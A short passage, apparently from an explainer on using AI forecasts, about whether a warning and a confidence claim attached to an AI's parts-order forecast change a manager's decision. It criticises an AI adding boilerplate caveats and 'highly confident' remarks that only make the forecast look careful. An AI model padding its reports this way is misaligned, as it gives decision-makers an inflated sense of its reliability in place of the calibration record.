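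The warning about the economy would fit almost any quarter. It gives the manager no probability and nothing to look up, and the interval should already allow for that risk. The manager would buy the same number of parts without the warning, so it can only make the forecast look careful. A remark that the AI is "highly confident" doesn't help either, because the record already shows how often its intervals are right.

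If the record had shown 90% coverage, the manager would have kept the order at 1,100 parts. The record would then have only reassured the manager, but that reassurance would have been justified because a poor record would have led the manager to change the order.
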